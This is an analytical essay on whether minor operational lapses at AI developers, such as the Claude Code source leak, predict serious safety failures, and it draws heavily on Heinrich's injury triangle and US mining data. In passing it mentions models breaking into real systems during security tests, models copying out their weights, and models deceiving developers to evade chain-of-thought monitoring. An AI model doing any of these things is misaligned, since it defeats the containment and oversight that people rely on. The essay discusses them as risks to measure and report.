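# Do small operational mistakes at AI developers predict serious safety failures?

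## What it would mean for small mistakes to predict large ones

Organisations that handle dangerous technology constantly make small mistakes but rarely cause disasters. Since at least 1931, people who study industrial safety have asked whether the small mistakes help predict the disasters. That year, the American insurance manager Herbert Heinrich proposed the injury triangle, the claim that serious injuries, minor injuries and no-injury accidents occur in stable proportions. In 2026, journalists, politicians and researchers have been asking the same question about frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models.

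On 31 March 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reported that the leak added to doubts about how well the company, which markets itself on safety, protects its own operations. In Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, Roy Paz of the security firm LayerX said that large companies usually put several checks between their code and the public, but that at Anthropic "it seems that the process wasn't in place". Anthropic denied that the release had bypassed its normal safeguards and blamed human error. Two days after the leak, Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. According to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026), his letter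 asked about both the leaks and changes to the company's internal safety policies, as if they were part of the same problem.

Others were less concerned. The opening post of *The Claude Code Source Leak*, a forum discussion, argues that the dangerous part of Claude is its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The weights did not leak, so the event was embarrassing and perhaps costly, but not dangerous. Dean Teffer of the security firm Arctic Wolf told IT Brew (2026) that the excitement was "a little bit overblown".

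That reply is about the harm the leak did. Paz was making a point about the company, and a harmless event can be good evidence about a company. Whether this leak is good evidence depends on how small mistakes and disasters are related in general. People tend to conflate three different claims about that relationship.

### Three claims

The comparison claim is that organisations with more lapses have more disasters. The warning claim is that a rise in lapses at one organisation makes a disaster there more likely. The prevention claim is that reducing an organisation's lapses reduces its disasters.

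All three claims appear in the discussion of Anthropic. Paz compared the company with other large firms. A commenter in *The Claude Code Source Leak* made the warning claim, concluding from three leaks close together that "something does seem to be wrong", possibly too much strain on the staff.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* makes the most careful case for the prevention claim. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Overseers read it for signs of bad intent, and a developer that rewards or punishes the reasoning during training may teach the model to hide those signs. Anthropic did this by accident in about 8 per cent of the training episodes of one model, after at least one earlier and independent error of the same kind. Redwood Research urges the company to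 repair its processes while such failures damage only its reputation. But it declines to treat the errors as representative of Anthropic's safety work more broadly, because the company did not rely heavily on readable reasoning in its case that its models were safe.

The comparison claim can be true while the warning and prevention claims are false. Suppose that five AI companies are always in a hurry and five are not. Each hurried company has about 20 lapses a year and a serious failure once in 20 years. Each of the others has 5 lapses a year and a serious failure once in 100 years. The comparison claim is true here. But suppose the level of hurry at each company never changes, so its yearly count of lapses varies only by luck. A jump from 20 to 27 doesn't help predict a serious failure in the coming year, so the warning claim is false. Now suppose one of the hurried companies buys software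 that checks every release for stray files, and its lapses fall to 5 a year. Its engineers still rush when they design safety tests, so its risk of a serious failure stays the same and the prevention claim is false too.

Whether small mistakes predict serious failures is a separate question from whether fixing them would prevent those failures. Suppose two companies have the same risk of a serious failure, but one logs every misplaced file and counts 200 lapses a year, while the other counts 20. The difference between their counts doesn't reflect a difference in risk. But if overwork raises both lapses and risk at each company, a rise in either company's count is still a warning, even though tidying up the files without easing the workload would not prevent any failures. Now suppose every developer leaves the same number of test machines connected to the internet every year. That number can't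 help predict which developer will have a break-in or when, but disconnecting the machines would still prevent break-ins.

Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A government choosing a supplier needs only the comparison claim, and can test it with records from many organisations. Someone wondering whether a bad month at one developer is cause for alarm needs the warning claim, and testing that requires records of the same organisations over time. Managers who want to spend money on reducing lapses need the prevention claim, which is the hardest to establish because someone has to change the lapses and then see what happens to the disasters.

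### Lapses, near misses, precursors and serious failures

People use "incident" for anything from a misdirected file to a death. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition for AI as of July 2025. In their working definition, a hazard is a condition of the system, such as a flaw. The hazard becomes a situation when it meets an outside environment, and the situation can lead to an incident, which either does harm or could have done harm but did not.

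An operational lapse is a mistake in running an organisation, such as a leaked file or a late report, that causes little or no direct harm. Most lapses are unrelated to any disaster.

A near miss is an event that did no harm but could have done so under slightly different circumstances. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the European Union's AI Act, defines it in much the same way. The chapter also commits companies to include relevant data on near misses when they report a serious incident. How slight the difference has to be is a matter of judgement. For example, the Claude Code leak was a near miss for the loss of Claude's weights only if the same packaging mistake could have published the weights.

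A small operational mistake can be a precursor, an event that forms part of a known path to a major accident and so raises its probability. For example, a developer testing how well a model can hack relies on containment, the technical limits that keep the model from reaching outside systems. If somebody configures those limits wrongly, the test may still end without incident, but the mistake has removed one of the few barriers between the model and other people's computers. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic and from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into real systems during security tests. The experts in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* similarly attributes the incidents involving Anthropic's own models to "a failure of operational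 security" and to two faults in how the models behaved.

It is less clear whether the leaked source code lay on such a path. Ghaffary and Anderson, in *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code*, quote the security firm Straiker, which warned that attackers could now study how data moves through the tool and craft inputs that plant a lasting back door. If Straiker is right, the leak was a precursor to attacks on Claude Code users, but not necessarily to the theft of the weights.

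A serious safety failure is an event at an AI developer that causes grave harm or removes a main protection against it. The main kinds are these:

- Someone steals the model's weights, or the model itself copies them out of secure storage. The developer's safeguards no longer bind whoever holds the copy.
- The developer loses control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
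- The safeguards against misuse fail, and a model gives substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or with a large cyberattack. The European Commission adds large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around monitoring, which removes a protection before any harm has occurred.

Lawmakers set different thresholds for a serious incident. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the policy archive behind AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Theft of weights and loss of control qualify only if they result in death or bodily injury. Misuse qualifies when harm comes from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from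 a single incident. (New York's law defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.) In California, only deception of the developer qualifies before any harm has occurred, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The European code requires a developer to report within five days that its weights have got out, even if no one is hurt.

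A theft of weights that injured nobody would be a serious incident in Europe but not a critical safety incident in California. The choice of threshold also determines how many events there are to predict. A definition that requires casualties excludes such a theft, although it is one of the events outsiders would most want to predict. That is the reason to count the loss of a main protection as a failure in itself.

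### Four numbers to keep apart

Arguments about whether small mistakes predict serious failures depend on four quantities. Nobody knows their real values for AI developers, so the figures below are invented unless a source is named.

The base rate is how likely an outcome is before one considers any particular evidence. If ten developers operate for five years and one of them has one serious failure, the base rate is one failure in 50 developer-years, or 2 per cent a year per developer. Evidence that doubles a developer's risk to 4 per cent deserves attention, but that developer still has a 96 per cent chance of a year without a serious failure.

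Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could occur, such as hours worked, flights or test runs. A developer with 12 lapses in 1,000 software releases has a lower rate than one with 4 lapses in 200, at 1.2 per hundred releases against 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found four cases of a model reaching the open internet during an evaluation, or about one per 120 million records. A better measure of exposure would be the number of runs in which a model had some chance of reaching the internet, which may have been far smaller.

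An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of an outcome change when a predictor rises by one unit. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 2 per cent risk has odds of 2 to 98. Suppose that a study of many companies finds an odds ratio for serious failure of 1.2 for each additional lapse in a year. Five more lapses would multiply the odds by 1.2 five times, or by about 2.5 in total, which would raise a 2 per cent risk to 4.8 per cent. That is a strong relationship, but it would be a weak one if the ratio were 1.2 per hundred lapses. An odds ratio can support the comparison claim or the warning claim, depending on whether the researchers compared companies or followed them through time. It cannot establish the prevention claim on its own, because an association between lapses and failures does not show that the lapses cause the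 failures.

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose 60 per cent of developers with careless safety work leak something in a given year, compared with 30 per cent of careful ones. The likelihood ratio of a leak is then 2, so a leak should raise an estimated one-in-five chance that a developer is careless (odds of 1 to 4) to one in three (odds of 2 to 4). If careful developers leak just as often as careless ones, the ratio is 1 and a leak provides no evidence of carelessness. Even a one-in-three chance of carelessness does not make a disaster likely, since a careless developer may get through most years without one.

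### Why the evidence has to come from elsewhere

There are too few AI developers to find these ratios by comparing their lapses and checking which of them had serious failures. The chairs drafted the European Commission's chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under its obligations.

There are also too few serious failures to test the prediction. If each of ten developers had a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure each year, there would be a 55 per cent chance of seeing none in three years. If the annual rate were 4 per cent, that chance would still be 29 per cent. Three years without a serious failure would therefore favour the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of less than 2, and could not show whether the companies that leak more also fail more.

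New reporting laws will give outsiders limited help. California exempts critical incident reports from its public records law, and the yearly summaries that begin in 2027 will be anonymous and aggregated, according to the text in AGORA. Readers will not be able to use the summaries to match a failure to the company that had it, or to that company's earlier lapses.

Unlike AI, mining, construction, chemicals, aviation and nuclear power have many comparable sites, long records, and enough deaths and near-disasters to count. Wei and Heim drew on nine older industries, including nuclear power, aviation, dams and rail, to work out a related question, how governments should collect reports of AI incidents. The numbers from older industries will not transfer to AI, because a sprained wrist in a mine is very different from a misplaced archive at a software company. But experience in those industries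 may still help explain when small events predict large ones.

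## Where the injury triangle came from and what is wrong with it

Herbert Heinrich was assistant superintendent of the engineering and inspection division at Travelers, an insurance company. Travelers had to pay when its customers' workers got hurt, so it had a financial reason to want fewer accidents. In 1929 it published Heinrich's *The foundation of a major injury*, and the triangle in his 1931 textbook, *Industrial Accident Prevention*, has the same title. In the textbook he estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury.

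Heinrich concluded from this that accidents that do little or no harm are common enough for a company to learn from them before anybody gets badly hurt. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant who has spent years arguing against Heinrich's ideas, quotes Heinrich as writing that minor injuries hold "the most valuable clues to accident causes" (*Reviewing Heinrich*, 2011). That is true only if minor and major accidents have causes in common. The common-cause hypothesis is that they arise from the same causes, so fixing the causes of minor accidents prevents major ones.

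In the late 1960s Frank Bird, another American insurance man, revised the ratio using about 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies. For each major injury he counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents that caused neither injury nor damage. According to *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014), Bird and his co-author George Germain also asserted that preventing minor accidents and near misses would reduce serious accidents in proportion. This is a strong form of the prevention claim, because it implies that a company that halves its small accidents should also halve its serious ones.

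Others added levels to the bottom of the triangle. A 2003 pyramid from the marine business of the oil company ConocoPhillips has 300,000 "at-risk behaviors" for each death, a number its makers estimated.

### The 88 per cent

Separately from the triangle, Heinrich attributed 88 per cent of accidents to unsafe acts by people and 10 per cent to unsafe machines or conditions, and considered the other 2 per cent unpreventable. He used 75,000 cases, 12,000 from closed insurance claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records. Manuele found that the 1959 edition of the textbook attributes the triangle to a different study, of "over 5,000 cases", although some accounts say the triangle also came from the 75,000.

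The 88 per cent depends heavily on Heinrich's decision to attribute each accident to either a person or a machine, never both. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, he explained his reasoning with the example of a worker who removes the guard from a lathe, against instructions, and gets hurt by the gears. Insurers would record this as a machine accident. Heinrich objected that the machine had a guard, so the recorded cause should be "disregard of instruction". An engineer who wanted to prevent the next accident might ask why the worker took the guard off. If the lathe was impossible to clear with the guard in place, redesigning the lathe would help more than repeating the instruction.

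Officials in Pennsylvania allowed for more than one cause per injury when they analysed 91,773 work injuries from 1953. They found unsafe conditions in 92 per cent of the non-fatal injuries and unsafe acts in 93 per cent, so at least 85 per cent involved both.

The 88 per cent figure makes the common-cause hypothesis look more plausible than it is. If carelessness caused nearly all accidents, it would cause both the small ones and the large ones.

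### Weaknesses in the figures

Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers. According to a history of safety science from TU Delft, a Dutch university, Heinrich did not disclose where the data behind the triangle came from. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of the textbook after Heinrich's death, told Manuele that he had only the earlier editions to work from.

Manuele doubts that the data ever existed. A sample of 5,000 accidents in Heinrich's proportions would include more than 4,500 that injured nobody, and companies rarely recorded those. Heinrich also kept changing his description of the 330 accidents without mentioning any new research. In the first edition they all "have the same cause". In the second they are "similar" and "of the same kind", and in the third they also involve the same person.

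Because Heinrich's data are missing, no one can tell whether he found the shared causes in his files or assumed them, so the triangle is not evidence for the common-cause hypothesis. The missing data do not show that the ratio is wrong, a point Rebbitt attributes to the safety writer Paul Difford, who made it in reply to Manuele.

The categories are also confusing. Heinrich counted any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner as a "major injury", a broader category than the name suggests. A minor injury needed only first aid. Manuele describes a safety director whose company had one death and 30 injuries requiring days off work in a year, and who thought this confirmed the triangle. By Heinrich's definitions, all 31 were major injuries. Bird's categories have also been labeled inconsistently. His 30 accidents with property damage appear under that name in one of Rebbitt's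 tables, but as "near misses" in a drawing of the pyramid.

Heinrich took the causes of accidents from reports that supervisors had filled in. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the consultant Judith Erickson says that some of them "had a stake in blaming the employee". James Howe, a former safety official at the United Auto Workers union, thinks Heinrich was "accurately reporting bad data". Manuele has read more than 1,700 investigation reports and judged the information on causes inadequate in about 80 per cent of them. Unreliable information about causes undermines the 88 per cent figure more than the triangle, because injuries can be counted by severity without knowing what caused them.

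Finally, the ratios vary enormously. Rebbitt reproduces these figures from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator:

| Industry | Reportable injuries | Other injuries | Accidents without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food manufacture | 1 | 5 | 48 |
| Oil production | 1 | 4 | 126 |
| Hospital | 1 | 10 | 195 |
| Construction | 1 | 56 | 3,569 |

The construction figures probably include many trivial mishaps, because otherwise an accident in the food factory was about 67 times as likely to cause a reportable injury as one on the construction site. Either way, we can't infer one industry's ratio from another's.

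Ratios also differ between hazards and over time. A 1991 study found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death in confined spaces. In British labour surveys, the number of less serious injuries for each major one rose from 12 in 1990 to 20 in 1995–96. In 2010, Martin Anderson and Michael Denkl examined the triangle for the oil and gas industry and found that Heinrich's values held only for large data sets covering a broad range of activities.

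### Why a ratio in pooled data is not a forecast

*Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) notes that most countries' statistics show some kind of pyramid, with many slight injuries and few grave ones. But national totals can form a pyramid even if no individual workplace's figures do.

A packing plant and a roofing firm could each have 330 accidents a year. At the plant, every accident might involve a knife. Usually the blade misses or a glove stops it, and sometimes it cuts a hand. At the roofing firm, every accident might be a fall from height. A harness or net catches most of the workers, a few get bruised, and two hit the ground.

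| | No injury | Minor injury | Major injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing plant (knives) | 290 | 40 | 0 | 330 |
| Roofing firm (falls) | 310 | 18 | 2 | 330 |
| Both together | 600 | 58 | 2 | 660 |

The combined figures match Heinrich's ratio of 300 to 29 to 1 exactly. Applied to each workplace separately, the ratio predicts one major injury at the plant and one at the roofing firm, but both happened at the roofing firm. Comparing minor injuries would be even more misleading, because the plant has more than twice as many as the roofing firm.

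If the plant buys better gloves and safer knives and halves its accidents, the combined total falls from 660 to 495. The triangle then implies that major injuries should fall from 2 to 1.5, even though the roofers are in as much danger as before. If the roofing firm had halved its falls instead, the total would have dropped by the same amount, but expected major injuries would have fallen from 2 to 1.

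Counting falls separately would help. If the roofing firm's falls rose from 330 to 495 a year, it should expect three major injuries instead of two, which would be a useful warning. But this works only if the proportion of falls that cause serious harm stays the same. If half the roofers stopped wearing harnesses, deaths might multiply while the number of falls stayed the same. Adding up an AI developer's leaked files, late reports and badly configured test environments creates the same problem, because the total could rise or fall with the leaked files alone.

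Real accident records mix accidents that could have been much worse with accidents that could not. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* describes a study of seven multinational companies, in businesses ranging from grain farming to ore mining. The researchers read descriptions of individual accidents and judged whether each could realistically have killed or gravely injured someone if it had happened again. On average, 21 per cent could have, with individual companies ranging from 10 to 36 per cent. A fall from a raised platform often could, but a back strain from lifting hardly ever could. The official American injury log doesn't separate the two kinds, so a foot broken by stepping on a rock in the car park counts the same as one broken by a forklift.

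The researchers concluded that the triangle was accurate as a description but not as a prediction. The claim about description needs some qualification, since they also found no constant ratio across the companies. They inferred the claim about prediction from the mixture of cases. Case descriptions can show that many small accidents could not have led to a death, but not how well a company's count of small accidents would have forecast its deaths.

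The triangle also doesn't show the order in which accidents happen, so the major injury may come first. People read an order into it anyway. Heinrich told his readers that a careless act occurs about 300 times "before" a serious injury, which makes it sound as if a company gets 300 warnings. Even if every accident had exactly a 1 in 330 chance of causing a major injury, a company would have a 37 per cent chance of having 330 accidents without one.

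### What Heinrich meant by "similar"

Heinrich's defenders blame his followers for much of this. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), an essay on the 1941 edition, stresses that he wrote about "similar" accidents. On that reading, the triangle compares a fatal fall with other falls, and gives no reason to expect that fewer slips and trips will prevent a refinery explosion. Heinrich also does not seem to have regarded 300 to 29 to 1 as a law. In the same edition, he gives another ratio, 2,553 to 82 to 1, and admits that probably nobody will ever know the exact number of accidents without injury.

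This version of the idea is clearly right in some cases. *Beyond the Safety Triangle* gives the example of an object that falls from a crane and may kill the person below, graze them or miss. The cause of the fall is the same in all three cases, so investigating the misses is a good way to prevent deaths.

In *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, Busch (2019) tracked down more of Heinrich's work than had previously been available to safety researchers, and found that recent critics attribute claims to him that his writings do not support. Misattribution sometimes works in his favour. *Beyond the Safety Triangle* says that Heinrich conceded, 50 years after he produced the triangle, that "different things cause severe injuries than the things that cause minor injuries", but he died in 1962. The words may come from the fifth edition of his book, which Petersen and Nestor Roos prepared in 1980.

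But the defence does not clear Heinrich entirely. Manuele quotes him as claiming that the main causes of no-injury accidents are "in average cases, identical" with those of major injuries. That claim covers accidents in general, and it came from Heinrich himself rather than his followers.

The word "similar" also creates a problem for the ratio. Manuele imagines a construction worker on the tenth floor who steps backwards into an unguarded hole. By Heinrich's figures, the worker would have a ten in eleven chance of escaping uninjured. This is absurd if the ratio is meant to hold within each kind of accident, as the later editions suggest. If the ratio is only an average over all kinds, it can't be used to estimate the risk from falls. It is still sensible, without any ratio, to investigate harmless accidents that could have ended in the disaster one is trying to prevent.

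Rebbitt suggests a more modest use for ratios, in which each company works out its own from past records and looks into any sudden change. For example, if a contractor reports far fewer near misses per injury than it used to, it may have stopped reporting them properly.

### Minor injuries fell faster than deaths

Critics' main practical complaint is that the triangle led companies to concentrate on the wrong accidents. Michael Taubitz, global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, told Safety+Health that he and his colleagues noticed that the hazards killing workers had nothing to do with the sprains and strains in the injury statistics. When they took this to senior management, he said, the triangle was "a huge barrier" because people across the industry believed that driving minor injuries almost to zero would somehow prevent deaths too. Marriott similarly argues in *Triangular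 fallacy* that working on the lower levels of the triangle takes attention away from high-risk events.

The trends fit this complaint. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* reports that the American rate of non-fatal recordable injuries (those that need more than first aid) fell by 51 per cent over 15 years, while the death rate fell by 25.5 per cent. Over the last ten of those years, the declines were 34 and 12.5 per cent. Krause, in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, describes the death rate over a similar decade as essentially level. In oil and gas, Anderson and Denkl found that deaths had not fallen for five to eight years even though minor accidents fell considerably, and they blamed companies' attention to minor accidents.

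Insurance claims show the same pattern. According to Manuele, between 1999 and 2003 claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Bird and Germain's claim that serious accidents fall in proportion to small ones. They do not show that work on minor injuries was useless, because the American death rate still fell by a quarter in 15 years, and nobody knows what it would have been without that work. Some of the fall in minor injuries may also not be real, since Rebbitt notes that other researchers attribute the widening gap to poor reporting. The evidence that the triangle itself diverted attention from deaths is mostly testimony like Taubitz's.

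National totals also combine offices with building sites, as the example above combined knives with falls. Researchers cannot use these totals to settle whether the warning claim is true, but they can test the claim on the records of individual mines.

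## Do minor incidents forecast deaths at the same workplace?

American mines must report every death, every injury that needs more than first aid, and certain dangerous events that hurt nobody to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration. Each mine keeps the same identification number every year, so researchers can check whether a mine with many small incidents in one year is more likely to have a death in the next. Yorio and Moore did this for 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), which is the strongest evidence so far that small incidents predict deaths at the same workplace.

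The mines ranged from underground coal mines to sand and gravel pits, which made up 46 per cent of the sample. For each mine and year, Yorio and Moore counted four kinds of incident:

- permanently disabling injuries (1,613 in all)
- injuries that led to days off work or restricted duties (99,643)
- other injuries that needed more than first aid (47,643)
- reportable events that injured nobody (22,140)

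The events without injury were near misses that mines have to report, such as explosions, roof falls, failures of hoisting equipment and fires that burn for more than half an hour. Trivial near misses, such as a dropped hammer that hits no one, do not count. About three-quarters of the events in the sample were falls of rock from the roof or from the face, the surface that miners are digging into.

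Yorio and Moore then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of at least one death at a mine in the following year changed with other quantities. There were 668 mine-years with at least one death. A year with several deaths counted once, so the 2010 explosion that killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine counts the same as a single death. Most fatal accidents killed one person, so the study is mainly about those accidents and provides little evidence about disasters.

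They first tested each kind of incident on its own, then put all four into one model with the hours worked at the mine in the year they were trying to predict.

| One more of these in a year | Odds ratio for a death next year, tested alone | After controlling for hours and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 (4.84–9.09) | 1.37 (1.05–1.82) |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 (1.07–1.14) | 1.01 (0.99–1.02) |
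| Other reportable injury | 1.19 (1.12–1.26) | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) |
| Event without injury | 1.08 (1.04–1.12) | 1.02 (1.01–1.03) |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals. If a range includes 1, the data are compatible with no association at all.

When each kind of incident is tested alone, all four predict deaths, and disabling injuries predict them by far the best. In the combined model, the two kinds of ordinary injury, which make up 86 per cent of the incidents, no longer have a detectable association with deaths. Disabling injuries and events without injury still have one, but the association for disabling injuries is much weaker than when they are tested alone.

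Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 events without injury raise the odds of a death as much as one disabling injury. They seem to have divided 6.63 by 0.08, but odds ratios multiply. Since 1.08 to the 25th power is about 6.8, the correct number of events is about 25, or about 16 with the adjusted odds ratios. Yorio and Moore conclude that there is no fixed ratio between kinds of incident.

### Why size makes such a difference

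A mine with 500 workers will usually have more sprains and more deaths than a mine with 5, even if both are equally careful. Mines averaged 5.48 injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays in the year before a death, about ten times the average of 0.53 in other mine-years. Per 200,000 hours worked, the averages were 3.62 and 1.70, a ratio of about two to one, so most of the gap in the raw counts came from differences in mine size. In the combined model, a mine with ten times the working hours of another had about six times the odds of a death. Similarly, an AI developer that doubles its staff and releases could have more leaks and a higher risk of serious failure without becoming more careless.

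Whether to adjust for mine size depends on what the forecast is for. An inspector who can visit only 100 mines wants to know where the next deaths will probably happen, whether from bad management or a large workforce, and can use the unadjusted odds ratios. Someone who wants to know whether a mine is more dangerous than others of its size needs the adjusted ones.

But Yorio and Moore warn that controlling for size can hide some of the incidents' predictive value, because size affects small incidents as well as deaths, and perhaps some kinds of incident more than others. Suppose a mine responds to high coal prices with very long shifts, and its tired workers have more accidents of every severity. The extra injuries would be a real warning, but the model would count some of the added risk as an effect of the extra hours.

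Putting all four kinds of incident into one model causes a similar problem. Mines with many lost-day injuries also tend to have many less serious ones (the correlation is 0.66), so each count adds little to a model that already contains the other. Either count can then look useless even if the two together help predict deaths.

*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) presented the same data to the mining industry and suggested treating the two sets of results as lower and upper bounds. On that reading, one more ordinary injury raises the odds of a death by at least zero and at most 10 to 19 per cent. The true figure is probably nearer the lower bound when judging how well a mine is run, because the upper bound includes the whole effect of the mine's size.

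### Dangerous mines or dangerous years?

These odds ratios can't distinguish the comparison claim from the warning claim. The method estimates one average association across all mines and years, so mines that are badly run every year could explain the whole association. To test the warning claim separately, researchers would have to compare each mine's bad years with its own good years.

Yorio and Moore also tried to predict deaths month by month, and no kind of incident predicted them. They attribute this to the huge number of months in which nothing happened, so the result is only weak evidence against short-term warnings. But the study doesn't support treating a bad month as an alarm either.

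The adjustment may also remove too little, because Yorio and Moore did not control for the type of mine. Gravel pits have no roofs that can fall, so a count of roof falls partly identifies which mines are underground, and underground mines have other deadly hazards that gravel pits lack.

This can't be the whole explanation for serious injuries. *Enhancing severe injury surveillance* studied American bituminous coal mines from 1996 to 2006 and adjusted for the number of employees and whether a mine was underground or on the surface. Severe injuries in one year were still associated with about twice the odds of a death at the same mine the next year (odds ratio 2.02, interval 1.17 to 3.46). The study graded injuries medically, on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, instead of by days off work.

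### How much the risk rises

The risk that odds ratios of 6.63 and 1.37 imply for a particular mine depends on the base rate of deaths, which Yorio and Moore misstate. They say that 86.3 per cent of mine-years had no death, which would mean that nearly one in seven had at least one.

The paper's other figures rule out a death in 13.7 per cent of mine-years. About 30 per cent of the mines were active in all 13 years and 12.5 per cent in only two, and the average was about 7.8 years. Across 27,446 mines, that gives about 215,000 mine-years, or about 188,000 after excluding each mine's first year, which has no earlier year to predict from. The 668 mine-years with a death are 0.31 per cent of the larger total and 0.36 per cent of the smaller. A rate of 13.7 per cent would mean more than 25,000 mine-years with a death.

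The 86.3 per cent may be a figure for something else, possibly the share of deaths that were single-fatality events, which Moore and colleagues put at 87 per cent in this sample. Nothing indicates that the mistake affected the odds ratios.

If one mine in 300 (0.33 per cent) has a death each year, an odds ratio of 1.37 for one more disabling injury raises the risk in the following year to 0.45 per cent, or about one in 220, with a confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.60 per cent. Among 1,000 such mines, if each had one more disabling injury, about four or five would have a death the following year instead of about three. Even the unadjusted odds ratio of 6.63 would raise the risk only to about 2.2 per cent.

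Large mines start from a higher risk. If a mine has a 2 per cent chance of a death next year, applying the adjusted odds ratio raises that to 2.7 per cent. A company with 50 such mines would then expect deaths at about 1.4 of them a year instead of one, which is plenty of reason to act. But the forecast for any single mine barely changes, because it will still probably have no deaths next year.

Small odds ratios can also compound. With an odds ratio of 1.02 per event, twenty more events without injury in a year would multiply the odds of a death by about 1.5.

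A warning system based on disabling injuries would miss most deaths. Mines averaged only 0.09 disabling injuries in the year before a death, so at least nine in ten fatal years followed a year with none. The system would also raise many false alarms, because the same average implies that only about 60 of the 1,613 disabling injuries happened at a mine that had a death the following year.

### Which injuries predict best

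In the usual categories, an injury that leads to one day off work counts the same as one that leads to six months off. So Yorio and Moore also added up the days of lost or restricted work at each mine in a year, and compared mines that had any such days with mines that had none.

| Lost or restricted days at the mine in a year | Odds ratio for a death next year | After controlling for hours |
|---|---|---|
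| 1–16 | 2.55 | 0.95 (not significant) |
| 17–100 | 6.30 | 1.75 |
| More than 100 | 17.34 | 2.69 |

Here the risk rises steadily with severity, as the triangle implies. It also rises with the average number of days lost per incident, but after controlling for hours, only an average above ten days made a significant difference (odds ratio 1.64). Mines with a few short absences were no more likely to have a death than mines of the same size with none.

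Moore and colleagues consider total days lost the best predictor they tried, but they recommend using several predictors and checking whether they agree. That is sensible because Yorio and Moore chose the cut-offs of 16 and 100 days after trying various groupings on the same records, and cut-offs chosen this way usually perform somewhat worse on new data.

Ordinary injuries are poor predictors of deaths partly because they often have different causes. Moore and colleagues list the ten most common causes at each level of severity. Machinery and powered haulage (the vehicles and conveyors that move material) account for 48 per cent of deaths, 39 per cent of disabling injuries and 21 per cent of injuries with lost or restricted days. About a third of ordinary injuries happened while workers were handling material, which is not among the ten most common causes of death. The pattern isn't perfect,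 since handling material also caused 46 per cent of disabling injuries.

A more informative test would compare accidents of the same type, such as whether harmless roof falls predict fatal ones. Heinrich's defenders say this is what he meant by "similar" accidents. Moore and colleagues did not attempt this test because even 13 years of records from the whole American mining industry contain too few deaths from any one cause.

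### When incidents follow deaths

Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, repeated the analysis with 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. Deaths were rarer, occurring in roughly 0.23 per cent of mine-years. Disabling injuries no longer significantly predicted them (odds ratio 1.13, interval 0.83 to 1.54). Injuries with lost or restricted days (odds ratio 1.02), other reportable injuries (1.04) and near misses (1.03) were now significant predictors, after controlling for hours worked.

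Yorio and colleagues attribute the change to the different period and sample. They also tested each kind of incident separately alongside hours worked, so lost-day injuries and lesser injuries were no longer in the same model. That could explain why ordinary injuries became significant, but not why disabling injuries stopped being so. The two studies' intervals for disabling injuries overlap a great deal, so the difference may be chance. Near misses are the only kind of incident that predicted deaths in both studies after the adjustments, but the two periods share seven years, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

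Yorio and colleagues also found that, in the year after a death, mines reported 67 per cent more near misses than would otherwise be expected for their hours worked. None of the three kinds of injury rose significantly. If the mines had become more dangerous, injuries would probably have risen as well. Yorio and colleagues think that miners become much more likely to report near misses after a co-worker dies.

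A jump in near-miss reports can therefore mean either that a mine has become more dangerous or that its workers have become more watchful. The same two-way relationship appears in other industries. Yorio and colleagues describe a study of 28 offshore oil and gas installations. Workers' views of how seriously their employer took safety predicted the next year's incidents, and the previous year's incidents predicted those views. On one large construction project, more injuries led to changes in the number of safety talks and audits, which predicted later injuries.

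The mining researchers disagree about what their results imply for prevention, even though several of them worked on more than one of the papers. Moore and colleagues expect that reducing near misses and minor injuries will reduce deaths by some unknown amount, even where the causes differ, because the effort would improve a mine's general safety culture. Yorio and colleagues say their results are about prediction and do not show that minor incidents cause deaths. They add that deaths could even rise if a mine concentrated on minor injuries and neglected the hazards that kill. Their caution is justified, because none of these studies tested whether deaths fell at mines that deliberately cut their minor incidents.

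### Checking the safeguards directly

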